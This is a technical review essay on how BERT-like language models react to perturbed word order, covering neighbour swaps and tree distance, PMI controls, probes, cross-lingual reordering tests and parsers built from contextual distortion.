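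The definition also limits what the experiment can show about hierarchy, meaning phrases nested inside other phrases. Since no swapped phrase contains another, a model could pass the test by dividing the sentence into a flat row of chunks, [The market 's] [pessimism] [reflects] [the gloomy outlook] [in] [Detroit], without representing how the chunks combine. Skrill and Norman-Haignere's work likewise shows sensitivity to phrase boundaries but gives no evidence of nesting. They strung together six-word noun phrases, none containing another, and found that in GPT-2's later layers the influence of a replaced word dropped at the boundaries between phrases.

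### Swapping neighbouring words

The case for hierarchy therefore rests on the third experiment, in which Alleman and colleagues swapped a single pair of neighbouring words in each sentence. The words are always one place apart, but their tree distance varies. Take "The old man fed the dog":

```
sentence
├── noun phrase: The old man
└── verb phrase
    ├── fed
    └── noun phrase: the dog
```

The path from "old" to "man" has two steps, up to the noun phrase and down to "man". The path from "fed" to "the" has three, up to the verb phrase, down to the noun phrase and down to "the". The path from "man" to "fed" has four, up to the noun phrase, up to the whole sentence, down to the verb phrase and down to "fed".

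| Words swapped | Tree distance | Phrase boundaries broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| old, man | 2 | 0 | The man old fed the dog |
| fed, the | 3 | 1 | The old man the fed dog |
| man, fed | 4 | 2 | The old fed man the dog |

Swapping two neighbouring words always breaks a number of phrase boundaries equal to their tree distance minus two. Two words in the same phrase have a distance of 2, so swapping them breaks none. Each further step in distance adds one boundary that the swap crosses. "Man" and "fed" have a distance of 4, and swapping them breaks two boundaries, the end of "The old man" and the start of "fed the dog".

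All three swaps damage the sentence, including the one inside a phrase. The second result is accidentally grammatical if "man" is a verb, as in "The old man the boats". The test is whether the damage to BERT's vectors grows with the number of boundaries.

Swaps across a phrase boundary caused more distortion than swaps within a phrase, and distortion increased with tree distance. The effect also grew from the early layers to the late ones. The gaps between conditions could widen simply because all distortions get larger with depth, but the rank correlation between distortion and tree distance also rose, and that doesn't depend on the overall size of the distortions. In deeper layers, more of the twelve attention heads, which run in parallel within each layer, showed a positive correlation.

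This result would be harder to predict from a flat row of chunks. In [The old man] [fed] [the dog], both "man/fed" and "fed/the" cross from one chunk to another, and one boundary is deeper than the other only because the phrases are nested. If distortion varies with this depth, the vectors seem to contain some information about how phrases combine.

A weakness of this test is that tree distance varies with the kinds of words involved. Neighbours at distance 2 are often an article or adjective and its noun, while larger distances often occur between a subject and its verb, or where two clauses meet. Alleman and colleagues chose the pairs at random and did not match them for word class. In the example, only the two swaps across a boundary move the main verb. Results from masking suggest that this could matter. Buder-Gröndahl thought that masking the main verb changes many other words' vectors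 because the verb is so informative, and Niu and colleagues found that masking one of two neighbours tended to change the other slightly more when a larger boundary lay between them. Perhaps words beside large boundaries are so influential that any disturbance to them has a large effect. Comparing pairs with the same word classes at different tree distances would help to settle this.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere looked for nesting on a larger scale, in passages with three paragraphs of three sentences each. The influence of a replaced word didn't drop more sharply between paragraphs than between sentences, as it should have if GPT-2 tracked the hierarchy. This is weak evidence against hierarchy, because a chat model wrote the passages and didn't always change the topic between paragraphs. It also concerns the structure of texts, which needn't work like the structure of sentences.

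### Allowing for familiar word pairs

To test whether BERT was merely reacting to the breaking of familiar pairs, Alleman and colleagues estimated how strongly each swapped pair goes together by its pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(w,v) = \log\frac{p(w,v)}{p(w)\,p(v)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of finding the two words together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the words were independent. Suppose "old" and "man" each make up one word in a thousand. By chance, they would form one pair in a million. If they actually form one in 50,000, they occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is $\log 20$, or about 3.

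Many pairs within a phrase did have a high PMI, so the concern was a real one. Alleman and colleagues first divided the swaps at the median PMI. In both halves, swaps across a phrase boundary caused more distortion than swaps within a phrase. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\text{distortion} = \beta \cdot \text{phrase} + g(\text{PMI}) + \text{error},$$

where "phrase" records whether the two words belong to the same phrase and $g$ can be any smooth curve. Whatever PMI explains goes into $g$, and $\beta$ is the difference that remains between the two kinds of swap.

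The appendix that sets out the method is slightly confusing about the direction of the regression. Its general formula predicts the type of swap from the distortion. For the PMI results, however, it makes the phrase variable the predictor, and the caption of the results describes a regression of distortion against phrase boundary. On that reading, the coefficients are differences in distortion, on the scale where unrelated representations score 1.41. The published values are negative, presumably because they compare swaps within a phrase with swaps across a boundary. Here are their sizes in hundredths:

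| Layer | PMI ignored | PMI taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

At layer 12, the difference shrinks from 0.042 to 0.031, so familiar pairs account for about a quarter of it. From layer 2 upwards, the reduction is between a fifth and about a third. At layer 1, no detectable effect of phrases remains. 1.41 is the wrong benchmark for judging the size of the 0.03 effect, because swapping two words can't change most of the sentence very much.

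Vectors at layer 0 contain nothing about the context, so the small difference there, 0.21 hundredths, must come from something other than phrases, such as an imbalance in the words and positions that the two kinds of swap tend to involve. The difference at layer 12 is twenty times larger, so such an imbalance alone is unlikely to explain it, although later layers could amplify an imbalance in their input.

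The control is good, but it covers only the comparison between swaps within a phrase and swaps across a phrase boundary. Alleman and colleagues don't report the same control for the steady increase with tree distance, which is the evidence for hierarchy.

PMI also measures only the association between the two swapped words, but swapping them creates up to three new pairs of neighbours. Swapping "man" and "fed" gives "old fed", "fed man" and "man the". BERT could react to any of these as improbable, regardless of what it has learned about the original pair. A fuller control would include the probability of the new pairs, or preferably of the whole perturbed sentence.

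Pairs are also a weak form of statistical knowledge. Hoover and colleagues recount that researchers have tried since the 1970s to build parsers from PMI alone. These parsers were useful for narrow tasks, such as choosing the correct modifier for a word from several candidates, but poor at recovering the structure of whole sentences. Statistics over longer stretches of text recover more of that structure. *Learning Unification-Based Natural Language Grammars*, from 1995, describes a parser that found constituents from the mutual information between sequences of word classes, without a conventional grammar. It made about two errors per sentence of fewer than 15 words, and five or six per sentence of 16 to 30 words.

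According to *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (2002), if a string is a constituent, the symbol just before it should carry information about the symbol just after it. For example, a noun phrase at the start of a sentence usually has a verb after it, while one that follows a preposition may well end the sentence. A noun phrase seldom has a sentence boundary on both sides. Counts of neighbouring pairs could not capture this relationship between the symbols on either side of a constituent.

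Function words such as "the", "of" and "and" are another cue. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) measured how often they stand at the edge of a phrase in many languages. The median share was 95%, compared with 58% for adjectives and numerals. A model that merely expected a new group of words to start at "the" would react differently to swapping "fed" and "the" than to swapping "old" and "man".

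How damaging this is depends on the claim being made. The control supports well the claim that BERT has learned something beyond the frequency of word pairs. No control of this kind could establish that BERT has learned phrases as opposed to statistical patterns, because a model would have to learn phrases from the patterns that mark them. A model that combined enough of those patterns to find constituents reliably in new sentences would have learned where the constituents are. But an experimenter can and should rule out the simpler shortcuts that lie between word-pair frequency and this ability, such as the one based on function words.

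### Untrained models and relatives of BERT

Skrill and Norman-Haignere's results suggest why the untrained models reacted in the same way to every perturbation. In an untrained GPT-2, replacing a word had a large effect at that word's own position, but its influence on other positions did not fade with distance. If every word contributes about equally wherever it stands, rearranging the words changes their combined effect very little, and the location of the phrase boundaries matters even less.

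An untrained model is a weak baseline for testing syntax, because a model that had learned only word pairs would also differ from it. In the published discussion, Alleman and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison with models trained on text with scrambled word order. If those models also reacted more strongly to broken phrases, it would be hard to attribute the effect to learned phrase structure.

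They repeated the experiments in four other trained models and found broadly the same trends. To save space, they show only the results for swapping neighbouring words.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | How it differs from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 12 | 125 million | The same design with a revised training procedure |
| ALBERT | 12 | 11 million | Reuses one set of weights at every layer |
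| DistilBERT | 6 | 66 million | A smaller model trained to imitate BERT |
| XLNet | 12 | 110 million | Predicts words one at a time, in varying orders |

ALBERT is the most informative of these. Since all its layers share the same weights, a trend across them can't come from early and late layers having learned different jobs. Applying the same operation repeatedly seems to be enough to spread information over larger parts of the sentence. Otherwise, the four add less evidence than a more varied set would, since three are close relatives of BERT and all five models are small. None is an ordinary autoregressive model like GPT.

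### Distortion and trained probes

Distortion measures how far the vectors move, but not what information they lose. Syntactic information could survive a large change or be destroyed by a small one. To connect distortion with information loss, Alleman and colleagues trained three linear probes on vectors from normal sentences, then applied the probes to vectors from sentences with two neighbouring words swapped.

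One probe predicted each word's part of speech. Another predicted the label of each word's grandparent in the constituency tree. For "dog" in "The old man fed the dog", the parent is the noun phrase "the dog" and the grandparent is the verb phrase. The third, a version of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, predicted the tree distance between every pair of words. Alleman and colleagues trained it on constituency trees instead of dependency trees.

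They measured the loss as the drop in the log probability that the probe gave to the correct label, which is more sensitive than accuracy. If that probability drops from 0.8 to 0.4, accuracy may not change, but the log probability falls by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The results are averages over 600 sentences for each layer and each tree distance.

| Probe | Relation between distortion and loss |
|---|---|
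| Part of speech | Weak |
| Grandparent label | Positive, but only for swaps across a phrase boundary |
| Tree distance | Positive for every swap, and steeper the greater the tree distance |

Distortion thus correlates more with losing information about the larger structure of the sentence than with losing information about single words. This is to be expected if the extra distortion from broken phrases is related to syntax. The weak result for parts of speech also makes sense, since "dog" is still a noun after a swap, and its immediate neighbours are usually enough to show this.

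These results call for caution, first because each relation is measured across BERT's layers. Distortion generally rises with depth, so anything else that changes with depth could also correlate with it. Second, the "correct" answers come from the original sentence, but "The old fed man the dog" no longer has the original tree, so even a perfect parser would stop reporting it. The loss of accuracy shows that the swap changed what the probe could read from the vectors, but not necessarily that BERT had become confused.

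Hewitt and Liang's objection to probes is weaker here than usual, because the same probe reads both the normal and the perturbed vectors and can use whatever it memorised in training on both.

### The part played by attention

Attention is the only step at which a transformer passes information between words, so a perturbation in one place can reach the other words only through it. Alleman and colleagues asked whether changes in the attention weights account for the effect of tree distance. For each word $i$, they compared the weights $a_{ij}$ in the original sentence with the weights $\tilde a_{ij}$ in the perturbed one, using relative entropy, and averaged over the words:

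$$\Delta a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{ij}\log\frac{a_{ij}}{\tilde a_{ij}}.$$

This is zero if the weights stay the same and grows as they diverge. For instance, if a word's attention was split equally between two others and is now split 90% to 10%, that word adds 0.51 to the sum.

After swaps across a phrase boundary, attention changed little or not at all in the early layers and progressively more in the last ones, much as the distortion did. In most cases, attention also changed more when the swapped words were further apart in the tree. Alleman and colleagues then removed the effect of $\Delta a$ with the same kind of regression as for PMI. The correlation between distortion and tree distance shrank substantially but did not disappear. They concluded that changes in attention explain part of the sensitivity to tree distance, and that distortion inherited from the layer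 below probably contributes too.

The regression can't cleanly separate these two causes. A layer computes its attention weights from the vectors of the layer below, so distortion in those vectors also changes the weights. Part of the effect that the regression assigns to attention may therefore come from distortion in the layers below. One could test this by running the perturbed sentence through BERT with the attention weights held at their original values, realigned to the moved words, and measuring how much of the tree-distance effect remains. Alleman and colleagues did not intervene on the weights and left the search for a causal connection between attention and the geometry of the vectors to future work.

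## Reordering phrases and clauses in English, Swedish and Russian

Alleman and colleagues tested only English, in which word order conveys much of a sentence's grammar. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" differ only in word order. In Russian, word endings usually show who bit whom, and speakers can put the subject, verb and object in any of the six possible orders. A model might therefore learn to rely less on word order in Russian.

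*Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street* (Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova, 2021) compares languages that differ in this way by reordering sentences in English, Swedish and Russian. The paper uses multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and multilingual BART, trained on text in 25 languages. BART has an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which reconstructs it, but the paper uses only the encoder.

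### Three kinds of reordering

Three perturbations in three languages gave nine datasets, each with 10,000 pairs of original and perturbed sentences.

| Perturbation | Original | Perturbed | Average length in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase inversion | He did not go to school yesterday | He did not go school to yesterday | 12.9 |
| Clause rotation | He manages to tell her that she has been resurrected | That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her | 19.9 |
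| Full shuffle | She wanted to go to London | Wanted London go she to to | 11.1 |

Phrase inversion reorders two to four words within one phrase. Clause rotation moves whole branches of the dependency tree around the root, so the words inside each branch stay mostly in order. The full shuffle reorders words without using the parse.

None of these perturbations is a control for the others, because they move different numbers of words by different distances, and Taktasheva and colleagues applied them to different sentences. In all three languages, the sentences used for clause rotation are much longer than those used for the other perturbations.

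### Trees before and after

They extracted a dependency tree from each version of a sentence in two ways. One applied the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm to the attention weights of each head, and the other applied it to Wu and colleagues' impact matrix. Both methods started from the correct root. The measure of sensitivity is the difference between the two trees' scores,

$$\delta = \text{UUAS}_{\text{original}} - \text{UUAS}_{\text{perturbed}},$$

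so a positive number means that the perturbation made the tree worse.

In both models, phrase inversion and clause rotation made little or no difference, and the full shuffle made much more. For the Swedish sentence "Treubiaceae är en familj av bladmossor" ("Treubiaceae is a family of ..."), the trees from one of BERT's attention heads scored 0.86 both before and after a phrase inversion. A full shuffle of "Iyassu stoned me with gold" lowered the score from the same head by 0.33. In such a short sentence, that drop probably corresponds to the links for two words.

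With the impact matrix, BART's differences were generally smaller than BERT's and often close to zero, and on most of the Swedish tasks they were negative. Taktasheva and colleagues attribute BART's robustness to its training, in which it learned to restore shuffled text. This is doubtful, because the training shuffled whole sentences within a passage and left the words inside each sentence in order. The two models also differ in size, languages and training text, any of which could also affect the results.

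### Reading a small difference

A negative difference means the tree from the perturbed sentence matched the original parse better than the tree from the original sentence did. Even a perfect repair of the word order would only bring the difference to zero, so repair alone cannot explain a negative difference.

One possibility is a preference for linking neighbouring words, which requires no syntax. The annotation scheme used here, Universal Dependencies, makes "school" the head of "to", so the correct links in "He did not go to school yesterday" join "go" to "he", "did", "not", "school" and "yesterday", and "school" to "to". Linking each word to the next produces two of these six links. After the phrase inversion, "go" is next to "school", so the same rule produces three, and its UUAS rises from 33% to 50%, a difference of −0.17.

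A difference near zero is also ambiguous. The perturbed sentence is scored against the original parse, so a model would get the same score on both versions if it reconstructed the original sentence or if it did not use word order at all.

The trees were also inaccurate before any perturbation. Taktasheva and colleagues report UUAS scores from 0.20 to 0.54, with the lowest for the clause rotation data, at 0.20 to 0.21 from attention and 0.22 to 0.33 from impact matrices. A random tree over $n$ words contains any given link with probability $2/n$, so it would score about 0.10 on a 20-word sentence. If four-fifths of the links are already wrong, a perturbation can rearrange most of the tree without lowering the score much. This may be part of the reason clause rotation seems milder than the full shuffle, as the trees for the shuffle data scored at least 0.37.

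Sentence probabilities help to determine whether the models recovered the original parse or were insensitive to the reordering. Taktasheva and colleagues masked each word in turn and averaged the log probabilities that the model gave to the hidden words, which approximates string probability for a masked language model. Phrase inversion lowered this average the least, while clause rotation and the full shuffle lowered it considerably more. Clause rotation therefore affected the models' predictions, although the extracted trees hardly changed. This doesn't show that the models recovered the original parse, because the drop could come entirely from improbable words where two clauses newly meet.

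On this reading, there is little conflict with Alleman and colleagues' finding that BERT reacts to broken phrases. Distortion measures any movement of the vectors, whereas an extracted tree changes only when a different tree gets the highest total. A perturbation that cut every number in an impact matrix by a third, for example, would leave the tree unchanged. The perturbations also differ. Alleman and colleagues found larger distortions when a swap broke up phrases and mixed their words with others. Phrase inversion and clause rotation mostly keep a phrase's words together, so the paper's results also suggest a smaller effect here than from a full shuffle.

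Another measure, token identifiability, comes from *How effective is BERT without word ordering?* (Hessel and Schofield, 2021). It matches the vectors of a sentence with those of its reordered copy by similarity, counts how many words are matched with themselves, and divides by the number expected by chance. Taktasheva and colleagues write that identifiability falls towards the last layers after phrase inversion and clause rotation but is high after a full shuffle. Taken literally, this would mean that the most drastic perturbation changes the vectors least. Their figure covers only phrase inversion and clause rotation in Russian, so they plot no data for the full shuffle.

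Hessel and Schofield's own results for fully shuffled English are clearer. Identifiability in BERT fell in the later layers but stayed at roughly 16 times chance or better. Evidently, a word's vector can change somewhat and still be more similar to its original than to the vectors of the other words.

### Switching off word positions

Taktasheva and colleagues also replaced the models' position vectors with random numbers or zeros, without retraining, and repeated the tests. The differences in UUAS hardly changed for the trees from BERT's attention heads. Zeroing the position vectors affected the results from the impact matrices for BERT but not for BART. They concluded that the models barely use positional information to build syntactic trees.

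The attention result can't support this conclusion. Without position vectors, the model can't distinguish a sentence from its shuffled copy. Each word has the same vector at layer 0 in both, and the attention weights depend only on the vectors, so every later layer also computes the same vectors for both. The two trees must then be identical, apart from accidents such as a changed capital letter, and $\delta$ is zero for every perturbation, even a full shuffle, whatever the model has learned. With position vectors, $\delta$ was already close to zero for phrase inversion and clause rotation, so removing them could barely change it. A better test would compare the UUAS of the original sentences with and without position vectors.

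Even that test would be limited, because a trained model keeps whatever it learned with the help of positions. The same limitation applies to *A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings* (2024), in which Ghosh, Vashishth and colleagues zeroed the position vectors of BERT models for up to 22 languages and then trained the models further on particular tasks. Dependency parsing accuracy fell most in languages with little inflection, such as Chinese and Vietnamese, and much less in Finnish and Turkish, where endings carry more of the grammar. The correlation between the relative loss in UAS and a rough measure of inflection was −0.88.

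Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, instead trained 21 models from scratch in seven languages, with and without position encodings. They didn't find this pattern. Parsing was generally far worse without position encodings, and in Basque, which has very flexible word order, it fell by 40 points compared with the best type of encoding. They point out that heavily inflected languages tended to score lower on parsing even with position encodings, so these languages had less to lose. The training settings arguably favoured the models with position encodings, but settings alone are unlikely to explain a 40-point loss. Masked language models seem to need word positions to learn syntax, even in a language that allows many word orders.

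### When a reordering breaks no rule

Free word order also makes it harder to say which perturbations break the syntax. Phrase inversion breaks the syntax of all three languages, because even in Russian the preposition "v" ("to") has to come before "shkolu" ("school"). Clause rotation is less clear. "That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her" is stilted English but arguably grammatical. The Swedish version, "Att hon har uppstått han lyckas berätta för henne", is plainly wrong. Swedish puts the verb second in a main clause, so "lyckas" ("manages") should come before "han" ("he").

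Taktasheva and colleagues used rules for each language to filter out rotated sentences that were still acceptable, but such rules are unlikely to catch them all. The researchers found more insensitive attention heads in Russian than in English or Swedish, particularly for clause rotation. This could mean that the models are less sensitive to Russian syntax, or that the rotated Russian sentences were more acceptable.

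Turkish shows how one might separate the two. It also allows all six orders of subject, verb and object, but it forbids some reorderings inside embedded clauses. "Hasan'ın makaleyi yazdığını biliyorum" means "I know that Hasan wrote the article", and it becomes ungrammatical if "makaleyi" ("article") and "yazdığını" ("wrote") change places. *TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, 2025), a set of Turkish sentence pairs, includes 1,000 pairs of this kind. All 30 Turkish speakers in the study rated the grammatical sentences higher on average. Nine models with 185 million to 12 billion parameters gave the grammatical sentence a higher string probability in at least 98% of pairs.

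They also tested whether models could still tell a correct case ending from a wrong one in the permitted orders. EuroLLM, a multilingual model with nine billion parameters, chose correctly in 97% of simple transitive sentences in the usual order (subject, object, verb) but in only 81% when the object came first and the subject second. All 30 speakers still preferred the correct endings in that order. A reordering that breaks no rule can therefore lower a model's accuracy, perhaps because the order is rare. In a language like Turkish or Russian, permitted reorderings would be good controls for forbidden ones.

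### Later tests in other languages

Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-R, in five languages. They hid one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language, reordered the sentence, and counted how often the model's first guess was exactly right. These are the percentages for BERT:

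| Language | Original | Content words shuffled | Heads and dependents swapped | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| German | 14.3 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | 25.1 | 14.3 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Russian | 27.6 | 11.9 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Chinese | 44.3 | 22.3 | 13.3 | 2.3 |

Russian's case endings did not visibly reduce the damage from a full shuffle. In every language but German, swapping heads with their dependents did more damage than shuffling the content words. This difference may not reflect sensitivity to syntax, because the head swaps moved between 34% and 57% of the words and the content-word shuffles only 16% to 27%. Head swaps moved the smallest share of words in German, which may be why they did the least damage there.

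Freedom of word order also did not predict robustness in models trained on reordered text. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, trained small autoregressive models on ten European languages, including Swedish, with the words reordered to varying degrees. Irregular order made every language harder for the models to predict, but languages with free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were not affected significantly less as a group than those with fixed order (p = 0.55). Statistics of each language's vocabulary explained the differences between languages better than freedom of word order did.

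The broadest survey, *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2022), covers more than 120 languages, though most of them in only one task. It shuffled characters and pieces of words and measured how well three multilingual models still performed tasks such as finding a sentence's translation. Performance depended much more on whether adjacent text stayed together than on how far it had moved. The main exception was a task built from pairs of sentences that arrange nearly the same words differently. The relationship was also weaker for languages written in Chinese characters.

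This suggests that clause rotation may have a small effect simply because it leaves most words beside their old neighbours. To show that clauses themselves matter, an experimenter would have to compare clause rotation with a control that moves strings of the same length by the same distance and separates as many neighbouring words, but cuts across clause boundaries.

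## Recovering parse trees by replacing, isolating and moving spans

Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, turned three of the constituency tests that linguists apply by hand into perturbations and built a parser on them. They ran the tests on every span (string of consecutive words) in a sentence, expecting that perturbing a constituent would change a masked language model's vectors less than perturbing a non-constituent of the same length. Because they assembled the resulting scores into complete trees, their results bear on whether the model encodes syntax, not only on whether it is sensitive to it.

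### Three tests on one sentence

Their example is "They watched a film this afternoon", in which "a film" is a constituent and "film this" is not. In the table, □ stands for the mask.

| Perturbation | "a film" | "film this" | Vectors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the span with one mask | they watched □ this afternoon | they watched a □ afternoon | Words outside the span |
| Mask everything around it | □ a film □ | □ film this □ | Words inside the span |
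| Move it to the front | a film, they watched, this afternoon | film this, they watched a, afternoon | All six words |
| Move it to the end | they watched, this afternoon, a film | they watched a, afternoon, film this | All six words |

Replacing a span with a single mask, whatever the span's length, imitates the pronoun test, because the mask could stand for "it" or any other word that fits. If the span is a constituent, the vectors of the words outside it shouldn't depend much on the words inside it. Isolating a span imitates the test of whether a phrase can stand alone as an answer, and assumes that a constituent means much the same without its context.

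A non-constituent can do fairly well on the replacement test. For example, an adjective such as "lovely" would fit the gap in "they watched a □ afternoon". The resulting sentence isn't obviously ungrammatical, although it now means that they watched the afternoon.

Li and Lu measure distortion with the square of the distance that Alleman and colleagues used, but without standardising the features. A move cuts the sentence into three pieces, which they score separately, so the two moves give six scores. Replacing and isolating give one each. For a span in the middle of a sentence, the span score is the average of all eight:

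$$d = \tfrac{1}{8}\,(d_{\text{replace}} + d_{\text{isolate}} + d_{\text{move}})$$

A span at the beginning or end of the sentence has only six scores, because moving it leaves two pieces instead of three. Averaging stops such spans from scoring lower just because they have fewer scores to add up, but they still have another advantage. For example, moving "they watched" to the front changes only a comma, so one of its two moves should cause little distortion even though it isn't a constituent.

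### Correcting for the length of a span

Long spans tend to have low scores whether or not they are constituents. Isolating "a film" hides four of the sentence's six words, while isolating "they watched a film this" hides only one, so the vectors in the longer span keep most of their context. Every binary tree over six words contains the same number of spans, so a search for the lowest total score would favor trees with long spans.

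Li and Lu correct for this by comparing each span only with spans of the same length in the same sentence. If $d(i,j)$ is the score of the span from word $i$ to word $j$, the normalised score is

$$\hat d(i,j) = \frac{d(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum d(i',j')^2}}$$

where the sum runs over all the spans of that length. Suppose the five two-word spans, from left to right, score 4, 5, 2, 6 and 2, and the two five-word spans score 1.5 and 1. (These numbers are invented.) The divisor is $\sqrt{85}$, or 9.2, for the two-word spans and $\sqrt{3.25}$, or 1.8, for the five-word ones.

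| Span | Constituent? | Score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a film | Yes | 2 | 0.22 |
| film this | No | 6 | 0.65 |
| watched a film this afternoon | Yes | 1 | 0.55 |
| they watched a film this | No | 1.5 | 0.83 |

Before the correction, "they watched a film this" looked more like a constituent than "a film" did. Afterwards it looks much less like one.

The correction has the side effect of favouring evenly divided trees, because a sentence contains fewer long spans than short ones. If every span caused the same distortion, each two-word span in this sentence would have a normalised score of $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45, and each five-word span $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. The lowest-scoring tree would then divide the sentence into halves of three words, with a total of 1.89 (leaving out the whole sentence), while the right-branching tree would total 2.23. Evenly divided trees are a poor guess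 for English, whereas the parser of Wu and colleagues had a rule that favoured right-branching ones. This makes Li and Lu's score on English more impressive, but the correction may also make their method miss some long constituents.

### Finding the lowest-scoring tree

The parser looks for the binary tree whose spans have the lowest total score. A 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion binary trees but only 210 spans, and a standard method called chart parsing exploits this. It fills in a table with the cost of the best tree for each span:

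$$s^*(i,j) = \hat d(i,j) + \min_k\,\big[s^*(i,k) + s^*(k+1,j)\big]$$

The total score of the best tree for a span is the span's own score plus the totals of the best trees for its two parts, and the parser cuts the span where this sum is smallest. It starts with the shortest spans, so the totals for both parts have already been computed when it needs them. For "watched a film" in the invented example, a cut after "watched" keeps "a film" together and adds 0.22, while a cut after "a" keeps "watched a" together and adds 0.54, so the parser chooses the first. Single words are in every tree, so they don't affect the choice. When the parser reaches the whole sentence, it traces the chosen cuts back down to recover the tree.

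### Results in English and eight other languages

On the Penn Treebank, the trees from the standard small version of BERT had an F1 score of 49.0. The other three models scored similarly, with 48.2 for the larger BERT and 46.7 and 48.8 for the two sizes of RoBERTa. The table compares the small BERT with three other sources of trees. The trained grammar is a set of phrase-building rules whose probabilities a neural network learned from unparsed sentences. The last four columns give the percentage of constituents of each type that the trees contain.

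| Trees | F1 | Noun phrases | Prepositional phrases | Verb phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | 39.8 | 25 | 42 | 72 | 69 |
| Wu and colleagues | 42.1 | 45 | 51 | 47 | 52 |
| Li and Lu | 49.0 | 65 | 74 | 39 | 49 |
| Trained grammar | 55.2 | 75 | 69 | 42 | 56 |

The method gains a lot on noun and prepositional phrases but does badly on verb phrases. The trained grammar has almost the same weakness, so the perturbations are probably not the only cause. Li and Lu suggest that the method does well on noun and prepositional phrases because their meaning depends little on context.

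The margin over right-branching trees may be smaller than the table shows. *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences among Sentences* (Chen, Bollegala and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 46.4 from rerunning the parser with its released code. Trained grammars have also improved since. *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training objective that raised the F1 of five such grammars by an average of 7.85 points over four languages.

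With multilingual BERT, Li and Lu's method averaged 45.8 over Basque, French, German, Hebrew, Hungarian, Korean, Polish and Swedish. The best earlier method for extracting trees from the same model without training, which used attention weights, averaged 42.7 but scored higher in Hungarian and Korean. The trained grammar averaged only 33.4, though its settings came from English.

Li and Lu also tested the perturbations separately. These are the English F1 scores for the small BERT, which reached 49.0 with all three:

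| Perturbation | Used alone | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | 25.4 | 47.2 |
| Isolating | 37.6 | 44.2 |
| Moving | 40.6 | 40.9 |

Movement matters most of the three tests, but none of them alone does much better than right-branching trees, so the gain comes from combining them. Movement supplies six of the eight numbers in the average, but this doesn't explain its importance, since normalising the three tests separately before adding them gave almost the same result (48.9).

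In German, leaving out movement raised the score on the development sentences from 43.9 to 45.7. Li and Lu say this is because word order is crucial to meaning in German, while English allows phrases to move around. This seems backwards, as German case endings allow freer word order than English does. Another possible reason is that German puts the verb second in a main clause, so moving a phrase to the front without also moving the subject makes the sentence ungrammatical, even if the phrase is a constituent. But Swedish has the same rule, and movement helped there by more than four points, so the reason is still unclear.

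### Judging the sentence instead of the vectors

Linguists check whether the altered sentence is still grammatical, which Li and Lu never do. The earlier *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (Cao, Kitaev and Klein, 2020) is closer to the linguists' procedure. Its parser runs eight tests on each span, such as replacing it with "it" or "did so", moving it to the front, or joining it to a copy of itself with "and". A classifier then estimates the probability that each result is a real sentence. The span's score is the average of these probabilities, and the parser picks the binary tree whose spans have the highest total score.

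Cao and colleagues made the classifier by training RoBERTa further on five million unparsed newspaper sentences, corrupting the sentence half of the time, for instance by shuffling or dropping words. Their parser's F1 score was 48.2. Li and Lu's method scored slightly higher, 49.0, without any extra training, but it used BERT. With the same small RoBERTa that Cao and colleagues used, it scored 46.7.

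Cao and colleagues also tried a classifier trained on linguists' judgements of sentences. It matched such judgements much better than the first classifier did (a correlation of 0.73 against 0.21), but the parser scored about six points lower with it. They suggest that failed constituency tests look more like random corruptions than like the subtle examples linguists write. One of their corruptions moved a random span to the front or end of the sentence, just as the movement test does when the span is not a constituent. The classifier's task in the parser is therefore somewhat different from judging grammaticality.

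They then improved the classifier by self-training. For each batch of sentences in turn, the parser produced trees, and they trained the classifier to accept the tests on spans in those trees and reject the tests on all other spans. The average F1 score over four runs rose to 62.8, and in the best run recall of verb phrases rose from 33% to 68%.

This is a much better parser, but the improvement is weak evidence about what RoBERTa had learned before self-training. The share of prepositional phrases that passed the "did so" test, which is meant for verb phrases, rose from 17% to 73% after self-training. "Did so" can't normally replace a prepositional phrase, so the classifier seems to have learned to recognise constituents directly, whether or not the altered sentence was grammatical.

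### Whether masked models are implicit parsers

Li and Lu claim in their subtitle that masked language models "are implicit parsers". One objection is that their method uses some parsed data, since they chose the layer by its F1 score on 1,700 parsed sentences. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) showed in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* that such choices can matter a great deal. They tested four parsers that learn from unparsed text, and using 15 parsed sentences to choose the settings raised one parser's score from 39.0 to 51.5. The other three gained at most 2.2 points.

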